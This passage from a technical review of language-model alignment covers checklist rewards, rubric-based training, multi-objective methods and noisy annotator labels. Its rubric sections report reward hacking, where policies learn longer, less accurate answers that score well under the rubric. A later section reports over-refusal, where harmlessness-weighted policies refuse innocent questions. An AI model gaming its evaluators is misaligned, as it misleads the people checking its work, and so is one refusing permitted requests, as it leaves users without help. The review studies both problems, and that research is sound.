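Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, come closer to that comparison. In work done at Apple, they collected 130,000 real user instructions and had a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters write a checklist for each. They first showed the model several answers of varying quality so that it could list the ways they might fail. The model then scored new answers from 0 to 100 on each item 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. If a program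 could check an item, such as whether a required word appeared, they averaged the program's result with the model's. They used a weighted average across items to decide which of two answers was better, then trained the policy with DPO on the pairs that differed most on at least one item.

Training with checklist ratings from a 72-billion-parameter judge raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on InFoBench, which tests how well models follow detailed instructions, from 78.1% to 84.1%. Training with Skywork, a leading reward model, raised it to 82.0%. Using the same judge without a checklist lowered it to 76.1%, so the checklist itself made a difference. On AlpacaEval, which measures general conversation, training with Skywork gave much better results than training with checklists. Checklists seem to work best when the user has already said what a good answer must contain.

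These results don't contradict JudgmentBench, because Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists mostly recorded explicit requests, while the lawyers judged qualities such as nuance. A direct test would use comparisons and rubrics from the same experts, which neither training study did.

### Policies that learn to exploit a rubric

Viswanathan and colleagues saw early signs of over-optimisation. Some policies wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. To prevent this, the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the response be direct and contain no unnecessary material.

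Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem in medicine and science. They distinguish a judge that applies a rubric wrongly from a rubric that omits something important. To detect the judge's errors, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 apply the same rubrics to the same answers. They then counted the criteria that the training judge had only just begun to mark as met but that all three stronger models rejected.

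With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. Both judges made similar mistakes. They accepted an answer that met half of a two-part criterion, gave credit for claims the answer only implied, or accepted a related point instead of the required one.

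Even with a better judge, training produced answers that did well under the rubric but were judged worse without it. After training with gpt-oss-120b on medical questions, the three stronger models preferred the trained policy's answers in 85.8% of cases when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers in 78.4% of cases when they did not. On a 1-to-7 scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

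The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6% required the judge to verify a claim or confirm that something was absent. Listing what an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The policy's answers became much longer and contained more incorrect claims. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not retrain the policy with different weights. The overall verdict also comes from models, and asking them to rate conciseness may have made them penalize long answers more.

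The result still casts doubt on gains measured with HealthBench, where 76.1% of the weight also rewards responses for including things. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b kept improving on HealthBench until the end of training, even though judges without a rubric preferred the original model. Gunjal and colleagues' policy may have gained partly in the same way, and they trained it with GPT-4o-mini, which proved easier to exploit as a judge.

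Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training without using stronger judges. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. This gap normally shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of when the stronger judges' rubric scores peaked. But the gap cannot show that the rubric is missing a criterion, because it only measures how closely the policy's usual answers resemble those it would write with the rubric.

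In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe rubric-based training as standard for tasks whose answers a program cannot check. To make the rubric harder to exploit, they remove a random part of it at every training step and score all answers to the same prompt on the remaining criteria. Removing 30% to 50% worked best. This stops the policy from optimising for the same criteria at every step, but it can't penalise a fault that the full rubric doesn't cover. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair the rubric before training. For the warfarin question, someone would have to think of adding a criterion against telling the man to stop his medication.

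## Training for several objectives that conflict

Ratings and rubrics score each quality of an answer separately, but developers usually add the scores together before training. If the criteria conflict, every user gets the same compromise, which is set by the weights in that sum. Developers can instead keep the scores separate during training, or let each user choose a compromise later.

With several objectives, an answer y to a prompt x receives a vector of rewards, (r₁(x, y), …, r_m(x, y)), one for each objective. A policy's result is the vector of its average rewards, (J₁(π), …, J_m(π)). One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of attainable results that no other attainable result dominates. A policy whose result is on the front can be improved on one objective only by making it worse on another.

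Suppose the two rewards for the warfarin question are thoroughness and brevity. The long answer C scores (1, 0), and the short answer D scores (0, 1). A medium-length answer, E, gives some detail and scores (0.4, 0.4). None of the three dominates another. If E scored (0.4, 0), C would dominate it and nobody would have a reason to choose E. Domination rules out only answers like that, so choosing between C and D still depends on how much someone values thoroughness relative to brevity.

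### The best policy for a weighted sum

The simplest approach is to choose non-negative weights that add up to 1 and train on the weighted reward w·r = w₁r₁ + … + w_m r_m. The rewards need comparable scales. If thoroughness ran from 0 to 10 and brevity from 0 to 1, thoroughness would almost entirely determine the weighted reward under equal weights.

With the usual penalty, the developers maximise, for each prompt,

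Σ π(y) · w·r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The best policy has the same form as with a single reward:

π_w(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(w·r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms, which gives w·r(y) = β · log(π_w(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_w)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π_w, so π_w is the best policy.

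Suppose the starting policy writes C, D and E equally often and β is 0.1. Under equal weights, the best policy writes C and D 42% of the time each and E 16% of the time. C's share rises to 79% when the weight on thoroughness is 0.6 and to 94% when it is 0.7, so most of the change happens over a narrow range of weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) cites older work showing that evenly spaced weights can produce very unevenly spaced points on the front.

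### Whether weighted sums miss part of the front

Many papers make the stronger objection that no choice of weights can reach some points on the trade-off curve. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* that fixed weights recover only the convex portions of the curve. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) also say in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* that weighted sums may miss solutions in nonconvex regions.

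Answer E seems to support them. If thoroughness has weight w, answers C, D and E score w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either C or D always scores at least 0.5, so no weight makes E the best single answer, even though neither C nor D dominates it.

But a policy can choose between answers at random. Writing C half the time and D the other half gives average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which are higher than E's (0.4, 0.4) on both objectives. Always writing E is therefore not on the Pareto front of all policies, so it is not a drawback that a weighted sum never selects it.

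The same argument applies to any two policies π and π′. If a coin toss decides which one to follow, the average rewards lie on the straight line between the two policies' results. The KL divergence is convex, so the mixture's penalty is at most the average of the two penalties. Each penalised objective, J_k(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), is therefore concave, meaning that a mixture scores at least the average of its parts.

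It follows that the results which some policy matches or beats form a convex set. Every point on the set's front lies on a line or plane that has the whole set on one side, and the tilt of that line or plane gives non-negative weights under which the point is best. Conversely, π_w is the only best policy for its weights, so no other policy can dominate it. When the optimisation is over all policies, weighted sums reach every point on the penalised front and only those points.

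Real training can still fall short, because a neural network cannot represent every policy. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) note in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that the objective is concave over all policies but not in a model's parameters. Averaging two networks' parameters is not the same as choosing between the networks at random, although a developer could keep both and do that. Training can also stall where the objectives' gradients cancel, even if a better policy exists further away. These failures come from the model and the training algorithm, so changing the objectives' weights may not fix them.

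### When a user may want the compromise

The remaining objection to weighted sums is that a user may not want to take a chance on which answer they get. Each patient reads only one answer, and the even mixture gives some patients a warning with almost no detail and others a page so long that they may never reach the warning. If a patient needs a score of at least 0.3 on both objectives, E always meets that requirement and C and D never do.

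A developer can express this preference by rewarding each answer with the lower of its two scores. E then earns 0.4, and C and D earn 0. This reward is still a scalar, so the standard method can maximise it. The weighted sum missed E because it maximised average scores when this patient needed a minimum on both, not because of a gap in the front.

Li, Qian and colleagues propose ParetoPO, which partly avoids the problem by checking which individual attempts dominate others. It would place C, D and E in the same top rank and use the weights only to order them within that rank. They developed it for agents that must balance accuracy against the number of tools they call.

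### Floors instead of weights

Some requirements are easier to state as a minimum score than as a weight. In constrained alignment, developers maximise one objective while requiring a minimum average score on each of the others. For example, they might look for the most thorough policy whose brevity score averages at least 0.3.

Li, Ju and Shroff describe the usual way to train such a policy. Each floor b_k gets a multiplier λ_k, and the policy maximises r₁ + Σ λ_k(r_k − b_k) under the KL penalty. A multiplier rises when the average score on its objective is below the floor and falls, though never below zero, when the score is above it. The multipliers act as weights that training adjusts. With only C and D available and β at 0.1, a floor of 0.3 on brevity leads to a multiplier of about 0.92. Floors save developers from guessing the weights, but over all policies they do not reach parts of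 the front that weights miss.

A floor on an average score also allows individual answers to score far below it. A policy can average 0.95 for safety by writing 19 perfectly safe answers and one that scores 0. Enforcing a minimum for every answer requires a different reward or a check before the answer reaches the user. Developers can set floors that no policy can meet, and the convergence proofs don't cover that case because they assume that some policy exceeds every floor by some margin.

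The policy and the multipliers can also keep changing in response to each other without converging. In a simplified problem with one number on each side and steps of size 0.1, every update moves the pair about 0.5% further from the solution, so after 100 updates they are about 64% further away than at the start. The KL penalty makes the real problem more stable. However, developers normally deploy the last model, and Li, Ju and Shroff say that the usual guarantees still cover only the average over all training steps. Their method predicts the next gradients and uses those predictions to correct each update. They prove that its last policy converges to the best one if training can choose any policy, and to a region around the best one if the policy is a neural network.

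*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) introduced MOPO, which also maximises a primary objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. MOPO updates the model repeatedly, computing each update from an explicit formula. Agnihotri tested it on an assistant task and on summaries of Reddit posts. The user must still choose the thresholds, which determine the compromise MOPO finds.

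### Changing the update when gradients conflict

Chen and colleagues proposed RACO (reward-free alignment for conflicting objectives) to handle objectives whose gradients point in different directions. It uses separate comparisons for each objective, so a summary can be preferred for quality but not for conciseness. It then calculates a DPO loss for each objective without training a reward model.

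Suppose a model has two parameters and the gradients of its two losses are g₁ = (3, 1) and g₂ = (−1, 1). With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted gradient is g₀ = (2.2, 1). Moving against g₀ lowers the first loss but raises the second, because g₀·g₂ is −1.2. Decreasing only the second parameter would lower both.

RACO adds a correction whose length is a fixed fraction, c, of g₀'s length. In this example, with c = 0.4, the correction points along g₂ and changes the update gradient to about (1.52, 1.68). The dot product of the update gradient and g₂ is now +0.17, so a small enough step against the update gradient lowers both losses.

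The correction is usually a blend of the gradients, and it can favour the objective that matters less to the user. RACO therefore caps each objective's coefficient in the blend at the user's weight for that objective. If the coefficients are 0.3 and 0.7 and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the capped coefficients are 0.3 and 0.2, so the second objective's share of the correction falls from 70% to 40%.

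Chen and colleagues prove that any point where RACO's training settles is also a critical point of the ordinary weighted loss, meaning that the loss has zero gradient there. In theory, therefore, RACO does not reach new parts of the front, though it may settle at a better critical point than ordinary training or make more progress in the same number of steps. The theorem assumes exact gradients, while the experiments estimate them from small batches.

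The better summary was also the longer one in 60% of about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, so quality and conciseness often conflicted. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, RACO was the only one of three methods to improve Llama-3.1-8B on both measures. But these measures track how strongly the model favours the winning summary in a stored pair, and a model can favour short summaries in those pairs without writing shorter ones itself.

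GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers to safety questions with those of two baselines, including a weighted sum of DPO losses. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won between 53% and 77% of the time across four models. At lower weights, it won less than half the time in several comparisons, including one at 43%. GPT-5.1 prioritized harmlessness, which put RACO at a disadvantage when its answers were more helpful but slightly less harmless.

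Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC) changes the reward signal instead. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, argue that a policy may need to get temporarily worse on one objective before it can improve on all of them. PLC therefore reduces the penalty for harming one objective when the others benefit. For two equally weighted objectives, suppose a token has a positive advantage A₁ on the first and a negative advantage A₂ on the second. PLC gives it the combined advantage

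0.5 · A₁ + 0.5 · m · A₂, where m = 2σ(−A₁/τ)

The temperature τ controls how quickly the penalty disappears as A₁ grows. If A₁ is 0.5 and A₂ is −0.4, an ordinary weighted sum gives 0.05. With τ at 0.05, m is about 0.0001 and PLC gives 0.25.

The mask m does not depend on how negative A₂ is. If A₂ were −10, the weighted sum would give −4.75, but PLC would still give about +0.25. If the second objective is harmlessness, PLC could reinforce a phrase that is slightly more helpful but extremely dangerous.

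PLC can also discourage compromise. If a policy writes C and D equally often, its average is (0.5, 0.5). Relative to this average, C has advantages of (0.5, −0.5), D has (−0.5, 0.5) and E has (−0.1, −0.1). Under equal weights, an ordinary weighted sum gives C and D advantages of 0 and E an advantage of −0.1. If PLC's rule applied to whole answers, C and D would each get +0.25 and E would still get −0.1.

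Leniency is useful only if training has stalled at a poor policy. In the concave problem over all policies, the gradients cancel only at the best policy for the chosen weights, so moving away from that point makes the policy worse by those weights. Tan and colleagues prove convergence by assuming that the masking fades near the end of training, but they acknowledge that the masking may persist for a long time in practice.

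In the main test of PLC, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an 8-billion-parameter PLC policy an average score of 7.49 for helpfulness and harmlessness. GAPO, which looks for updates that improve every objective at once, scored 7.03. A policy trained on just one objective scored 7.13, only slightly below PLC. The policy labelled as trained for helpfulness scored lower on helpfulness than the one labelled as trained for harmlessness, so the labels may be swapped.

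PLC's results also varied erratically with τ. The combined reward for humour and helpfulness was 2.68 at τ = 0.01, 1.66 at 0.5, 2.38 at 1 and 1.77 at 5. The variation could come from noise between runs or a real sensitivity to τ, and either would make the small lead less convincing.

### One model for many sets of weights

A developer who wants users to choose their own weights for the objectives could train a separate policy for each choice, but the compute required grows with every new set of weights. Model merging was an early way to avoid this. Rewarded Soups, from 2023, trains one model per objective and averages their parameters in proportion to the user's weights. This takes much less compute, but the merged model is not guaranteed to behave like the best policy for those weights.

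The formula for the best policy shows how to combine the models exactly. Let π₁ and π₂ be the best policies for two objectives taken separately. If the weights add up to 1, the formula gives

π_w(y) ∝ π₁(y)^w₁ · π₂(y)^w₂

This holds for the probabilities of whole answers. Multi-objective decoding, from 2024, approximates it with a similar combination at each token, which requires running every model at every step.

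MAESTRO, which Lee and colleagues released in October 2026, trains one model that takes the weight of each objective from its prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." The weights vary across training prompts, and PPO rewards each answer according to the weights in its prompt.

The choice of training weights affects which trade-offs a model learns. When Lee and colleagues drew mostly balanced weights, the model learned a good range of trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness but almost none between humour and helpfulness. Maximising the average result can hide such failures. If an update raises the weighted reward by one point for 90% of the weights and lowers it by one point for the other 10%, the average still rises by 0.8 points.

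MAESTRO therefore changes the distribution of weights as it trains. At each step it scores eight answers written under different weights and shifts the distribution towards the weights whose answers scored low. It then trains on 64 answers with weights drawn from the new distribution.

But a low score does not always mean the policy can improve much. With answers C, D and E and no penalty, the highest possible weighted reward is 1 when all the weight is on one objective and 0.5 when the weights are equal. MAESTRO could therefore keep returning to equal weights even after the policy had learned the best response to them. Using the gap between the current score and the best possible score would avoid this, but the developers would have to know the latter.

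The table gives results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a dataset of safety questions. Hypervolume is the area that a method's front dominates, measured from a fixed poor result. The next column gives each method's weighted reward under the weights where it performed worst. Bone Soups is a later model-merging method that trains its starting models on unequal mixtures of the objectives.

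| Method | Hypervolume | Reward at worst-served weights | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | At least 18.8 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 9.0 |

Training eleven separate policies took 101.9 GPU hours, and MAESTRO's front matched or exceeded theirs. A shared model cannot beat the optimal policy for each set of weights, so the separate policies were probably not optimal.

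MAESTRO had almost no advantage on Reddit summaries, where the objectives were summary quality and faithfulness to the post. Its hypervolume was 1.478, compared with 1.470 for Bone Soups, and it came third on average weighted reward. This task had much less conflict for any method to manage than BeaverTails did. The two reward models ranked pairs of summaries the same way 44% of the time, not far from the 50% expected if they were independent, while the harmlessness and helpfulness models on BeaverTails agreed only 26% of the time.

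A MAESTRO policy could also follow weights for a pair of objectives it had not been trained on. Its answers covered four to five times the range that the untrained model reached with the same prompts. However, both the training pair and the test pair included helpfulness, so this is weak evidence that the policy can follow instructions about completely new objectives.

### What the reward models counted as success

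The experiments on these four methods used small models and at most three objectives at once.

| Method | Objectives at once | Models | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Two or three | Phi-1.5 and other open models | Normalised rewards |
| RACO | Two | 4 to 8 billion parameters | Stored comparisons, judge models and GPT-5.1 |
| PLC | Two or three | 1 and 8 billion parameters | Reward models and DeepSeek-V3.2 |
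| MAESTRO | Two or three | 7 billion parameters | Reward models, including some not used in training |

People chose the better summary in RACO's stored pairs, but models scored all the outputs of the trained RACO, PLC and MAESTRO policies. A Pareto front based on such scores shows trade-offs between reward models, which may differ from the trade-offs that users care about. For example, MAESTRO's tests measured "humour" with a classifier that gave higher scores to brief, casual replies.

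A more serious problem was that, on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, policies with a high weight on the harmlessness reward refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals highly, while another harmlessness model penalised them. Part of the apparent conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness therefore came from that first reward model.

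MAESTRO still outscored the other methods under the new reward models, so its lead did not depend entirely on the reward models used in training. But changing the weights may not have the effect a user expects. When someone asked which animals they could hunt for fun, MAESTRO with equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness listed several and advised checking local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. A developer who raised that weight to protect the patient on warfarin might similarly get a refusal instead of the warning about bleeding.

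## Annotators of unequal reliability

The methods for handling conflicting objectives treat every comparison or score as correct, whoever gave it. But even when one answer really is better, some annotators recognise it more often than others. The standard loss does not account for these differences. Developers can try to estimate how reliable each annotator is, correct for an overall error rate, or help annotators make fewer mistakes.

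### A reliability factor for each annotator

Liu, Shi and Sun describe a common extension of the Bradley-Terry formula that multiplies the reward difference by a factor bⱼ for annotator j:

P(annotator j prefers y₁ to y₂ | x) = σ(bⱼ · (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Suppose the first answer's reward is higher by 1. An annotator with b = 3 picks it about 95% of the time, one with b = 1 picks it 73%, and one with b = 0.1 picks it 52%. An annotator with a negative b tends to pick the worse answer.

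The factor b also changes how much each choice affects the reward model. If the annotator with b = 3 picks the second answer, the gradient on the reward difference is 3 · σ(3), or about 2.9. For the annotator with b = 0.1, it is about 0.05. The predictions depend only on the product of b and the reward difference, so doubling every b and halving every reward leaves them unchanged. Developers therefore have to fix the scale, for example by making the average b equal to 1.

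Developers can use the same formula to decide whom to ask. Experts are most useful when the two answers are close in quality. One judgment provides information b² · p · (1 − p) about the reward difference, where p is the probability of picking the first answer. When the difference is 1, this is 0.20 for b = 1 and 0.41 for b = 3, but only 0.005 for b = 10. The most reliable annotator would almost certainly pick the better answer at this difference or a larger one, so developers learn little from the choice about how large the difference is. When the difference is 0.1, the same annotator's judgment provides about 20, compared with 0.25 for the annotator with b = 1.

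A single reliability factor can't describe a pharmacist who is reliable on drug interactions but not on topology. Liu, Shi and Sun mention models in which reliability depends on the kind of prompt or on the annotator's background. They also describe a method that chooses the prompt and the annotator together.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Suppose a pharmacist and two patients judge the same pairs independently. The pharmacist is right 90% of the time and each patient 60% of the time. The majority is right when the pharmacist is right and at least one patient agrees, or when both patients are right and the pharmacist is wrong:

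0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.792

At 79.2%, the majority vote is less accurate than the pharmacist alone.

A better rule weights each vote by the log-odds of the voter's accuracy, ln(p/(1 − p)). If errors are independent and both answers are equally likely to be better, each vote multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p), so the logarithms add up. The pharmacist's vote gets a weight of 2.20 and each patient's gets 0.41. The two patients' combined weight of 0.81 is too small to outvote her, so the rule always follows her vote and is right 90% of the time. Six patients would all have to agree to overrule her. The rule also gives the probability that the chosen answer is better, which is 95% when all three agree and 80% when both patients oppose the pharmacist.

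Developers rarely know these accuracies, but they can infer them from how often people agree. For two independent judges,

2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2p₁ − 1) · (2p₂ − 1)

The pharmacist agrees with each patient on 58% of pairs, and the patients agree with each other on 52%. The left-hand side is therefore 0.16 for the pharmacist with either patient, and 0.04 for the two patients with each other. So 2p − 1 is 0.2 for a patient and 0.8 for the pharmacist, which matches their accuracies of 60% and 90%.

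Dawid and Skene published a general procedure for this in 1979. A simplified version has four steps:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer for each pair.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy as the share of their choices that match the provisional answers.
3. Use those accuracies to calculate how probable it is that each answer is the better one.
4. Re-estimate the accuracies, giving each match credit equal to that probability. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates stop changing.

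In the example, step 2 rates the pharmacist at 82% and the patients at 76%. The patients' rating is too high because their own votes help form the majority. The next round gives 78% and 70%, and with enough pairs the estimates slowly approach 90% and 60%.

For each annotator, the full procedure estimates a table of the probabilities of giving each label for each possible correct label, so it can identify someone who calls too many pairs a tie. Each round leaves the recorded votes at least as probable under the model as before, but the procedure may stop at a solution that is only locally best. In the simplified version, accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would explain the votes equally well if all the answers were reversed. Starting from the majority vote normally avoids that solution.

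The procedure depends heavily on the annotators' errors being independent. Suppose the patients hold the same beliefs and so always vote the same way, though each is still right only 60% of the time. Because they agree on 100% of pairs, the equation implies that they are never wrong and that the pharmacist is right 58% of the time.

### Weighting DPO by estimated reliability

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) combines the Dawid-Skene procedure with DPO in a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). For each pair of answers, RGPO estimates whether the first is better, the second is better or the two are tied, then discards the pairs for which a tie is most probable. An annotator's reliability score is their estimated chance of giving the correct label, averaged over the three possible labels.

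RGPO then gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. It leaves out votes for a tie, weights the others by reliability, and measures how evenly they split with the entropy H, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. The pair's DPO loss is multiplied by

½ · (1 + tanh((1 − H)/λ))

The main experiments set λ = 1, which gives a unanimous pair a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair a weight of 0.50. Contested pairs therefore keep more than half the influence of unanimous ones.

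This step weights votes by reliability scores instead of their log-odds. If a pharmacist with a score of 0.9 disagrees with two patients who each score 0.6, the patients win the weighted vote 57% to 43%. The pair being judged then gets a weight of 0.51, close to that of an even split, whereas the log-odds rule would give the pharmacist an 80% chance of being right.

Huang and colleagues used two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, some of them experts, with four judgments per pair. They also used 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2, with each annotator's judgments listed separately. The table gives win rates against older GPT-4 models. The AlpacaEval figures correct for answer length.

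| Model and training data | Test | Untrained | DPO | DPO with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2 | 30.28% | 35.55% | 38.30% |
| Llama-3-8B, MultiPref | Arena-Hard | 36.90% | 43.70% | 46.60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2 | 49.12% | 50.82% | 51.95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiPref | Arena-Hard | 74.40% | 78.20% | 77.10% |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | AlpacaEval 2 | 30.28% | 28.78% | 31.82% |
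| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | Arena-Hard | 36.90% | 35.00% | 36.70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | AlpacaEval 2 | 49.12% | 44.34% | 46.42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | Arena-Hard | 74.40% | 74.80% | 76.90% |

RGPO improved on DPO in seven of these eight comparisons. But on HelpSteer2 it often only recovered performance that DPO had lost, and in three of the four cases the result was close to or below the untrained model's. The largest gains came with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. With Qwen on MultiPref, RGPO raised SimPO's length-corrected win rate from 73.09% to 80.05%. With Llama on HelpSteer2, SimPO's score on Arena-Hard fell to 6.1%, and RGPO brought it back only to 26.1%.

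Most of the benefit came from the estimated labels. For Llama on MultiPref, using the estimated labels alone gave 37.48% on AlpacaEval, while using the agreement weights alone gave 35.77%, almost the same as plain DPO.

But using the estimated labels also removed many contested pairs. RGPO classified 29% of MultiPref as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote, so it trained on about 19% fewer pairs. The smaller dataset explains the 19% drop in training time, which Huang and colleagues present as a gain in efficiency. They also tested another filter, which removed judgments that annotators had marked as uncertain. It scored 36.08%, but it removed only 4% of the judgments. A fairer control would drop as many pairs as RGPO does, choosing those with the closest votes. Without it, the experiment doesn't show how much RGPO gained from taking into account which annotators disagreed.

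The size of the gain is uncertain too. When Huang and colleagues varied λ from 0.5 to 3, the AlpacaEval score ranged from 36.07% to 39.08% with no clear pattern. All six settings beat plain DPO, but the spread between them was as large as the reported improvement.

RGPO also requires knowing which judgments came from the same person. MultiPref identifies its annotators, but some judged too few pairs for their estimated reliability to mean much. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of judgments as one person. Everybody who gave a first judgment, for example, counted as the same annotator. The estimated reliability of the six positions ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, and their average scores also differed. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that positions capture real differences in annotation behaviour. But positions can differ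 for other reasons, for instance if the later ones were filled only when earlier annotators disagreed. Even a real difference between positions would be an average over many people who weren't all equally careful.

### Correcting for a known rate of mistakes

Many datasets contain one judgment per pair and no identities, which rules out Dawid-Skene. If developers know that a fraction ε of the labels have been flipped at random, they can correct the loss instead. Let d be the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and let ℓ(d) = −log σ(d) be the usual loss. The corrected loss is

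[(1 − ε) · ℓ(d) − ε · ℓ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε)

When the corrected loss is averaged over correct and flipped labels, the terms in ℓ(−d) cancel, which leaves the loss that correct labels would have given. If ε is 0.2 and the better answer's reward is higher by 1, the corrected loss is −0.02 for a correct label and 1.65 for a flipped one. Since 80% of labels are correct, the average is 0.31, the same as ℓ(1).

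The corrected loss can fall without limit as d grows, so a flexible model may keep pushing the recorded answers further apart. Random flips are also the least dangerous kind of mistake. If 90% of careful people prefer an answer, randomly flipping 20% of their labels lowers the share preferring it to 74%. The fitted reward difference shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05, but that answer still gets the higher reward.

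The correction fails when mistakes are concentrated on hard prompts. Suppose 80% of pairs differ in tone and 5% of their labels are wrong, while the other 20% differ in what they say about drug interactions and 45% of their labels are wrong. The overall error rate is 13%, so the correction changes an observed share q to (q − 0.13)/0.74.

On tone, the correction raises the better answer's share from 95% to 111%, which is impossible, so training pushes the rewards apart indefinitely. On drug interactions, it raises the share only from 55% to 57%, when it should reach 100%. If patients share a false belief and pick the right answer about interactions only 40% of the time, the overall error rate is 16% and the correction lowers that 40% to 35%, favouring the wrong answer more strongly than the raw data did.

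### Discarding labels that conflict with similar answers

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents SelectiveRM, a method intended to handle error rates that vary from one answer to another. It doesn't need to know which annotator gave each label. It labels each answer separately as good or bad and looks for labels that conflict with the model's predictions for similar answers.

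SelectiveRM borrows from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a quantity from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. It matches labelled answers with the reward model's predictions, and the cost of matching answer i's label with the prediction for answer j is

‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + ℓ(rᵢ, r̂ⱼ)

The first term measures how different the two answers are, using fixed numerical representations zᵢ and zⱼ from a language model. The second measures how far the label rᵢ is from the prediction r̂ⱼ. Ordinary optimal transport matches every label, but SelectiveRM matches only a fraction κ, which Pan and colleagues set to one minus the estimated error rate. The matching with the smallest total leaves out labels that fit poorly with the predictions for similar answers, and training ignores those labels.

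They tested this on three datasets after flipping 20% of the training labels. The table shows how much of the variation in the unaltered test labels each method explained, where 1 is perfect. ILDE is the strongest earlier method they tried.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Loss correction | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
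| ILDE | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

The experiment did not test the problem that motivated the method. The flip rate depended at most on whether the true label was good or bad, so hard prompts had no more errors than easy ones.

Mean squared error also exaggerates the benefit. A model that fits labels of which 20% were flipped at random should predict 0.8 for a good answer and 0.2 for a bad one, even if it ranks every answer perfectly. These predictions can raise its mean squared error by as much as 0.04. SelectiveRM lowered the error by 0.013 to 0.032, so its advantage could come largely from more extreme predictions rather than better ranking.

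Testing trained policies is more informative, because GRPO rescales the rewards and mostly removes this effect. Policies trained for 20 steps with SelectiveRM's rewards beat those trained without correction on all three safety tests, for both Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA2-7B. DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers, and the gains ranged from 0.012 to 0.051 on a 0-to-1 scale.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes correct labels agree with the labels on similar answers more than wrong labels do. If most patients label the claim that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin as good, SelectiveRM may discard the pharmacist's correct label because it differs from theirs.

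### What a 39% error rate could mean

To show that noise is common, Pan and colleagues estimated error rates for five public datasets. They reported 38.97% for HH-RLHF and 47.77% for SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit votes, and between 1.44% and 6.09% for the other three. They used Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions, and didn't check the labels against a trusted answer key. The estimates therefore depend on how good the classifier is and what information it is given.

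The figure for HH-RLHF probably does not mean that people chose the wrong answer in 39% of pairs. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples, exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in the dataset's training set, which suggests that the classifier was given each answer separately. A good answer that lost to a better one would be labeled "rejected". The classifier could reasonably rate it as good, and Cleanlab could then flag the label even though the comparison was sound. This would also explain why the two datasets built from comparisons had far higher estimates than the three built from ratings of individual answers.

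Relabelling a sample would test whether 39% of the labels are really wrong. If people made independent random errors on 39% of pairs, two annotators would agree on only 52% of them, barely more than by chance. Agreement well above that would rule out this much random error, but not shared mistakes, which also make annotators agree. Cleanlab can also miss shared mistakes, because a classifier can learn a common mistake and then flag the few labels that contradict it. The 39% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true error rate. To measure that rate, someone would have to check a random sample of pairs carefully enough to know which answers were better.

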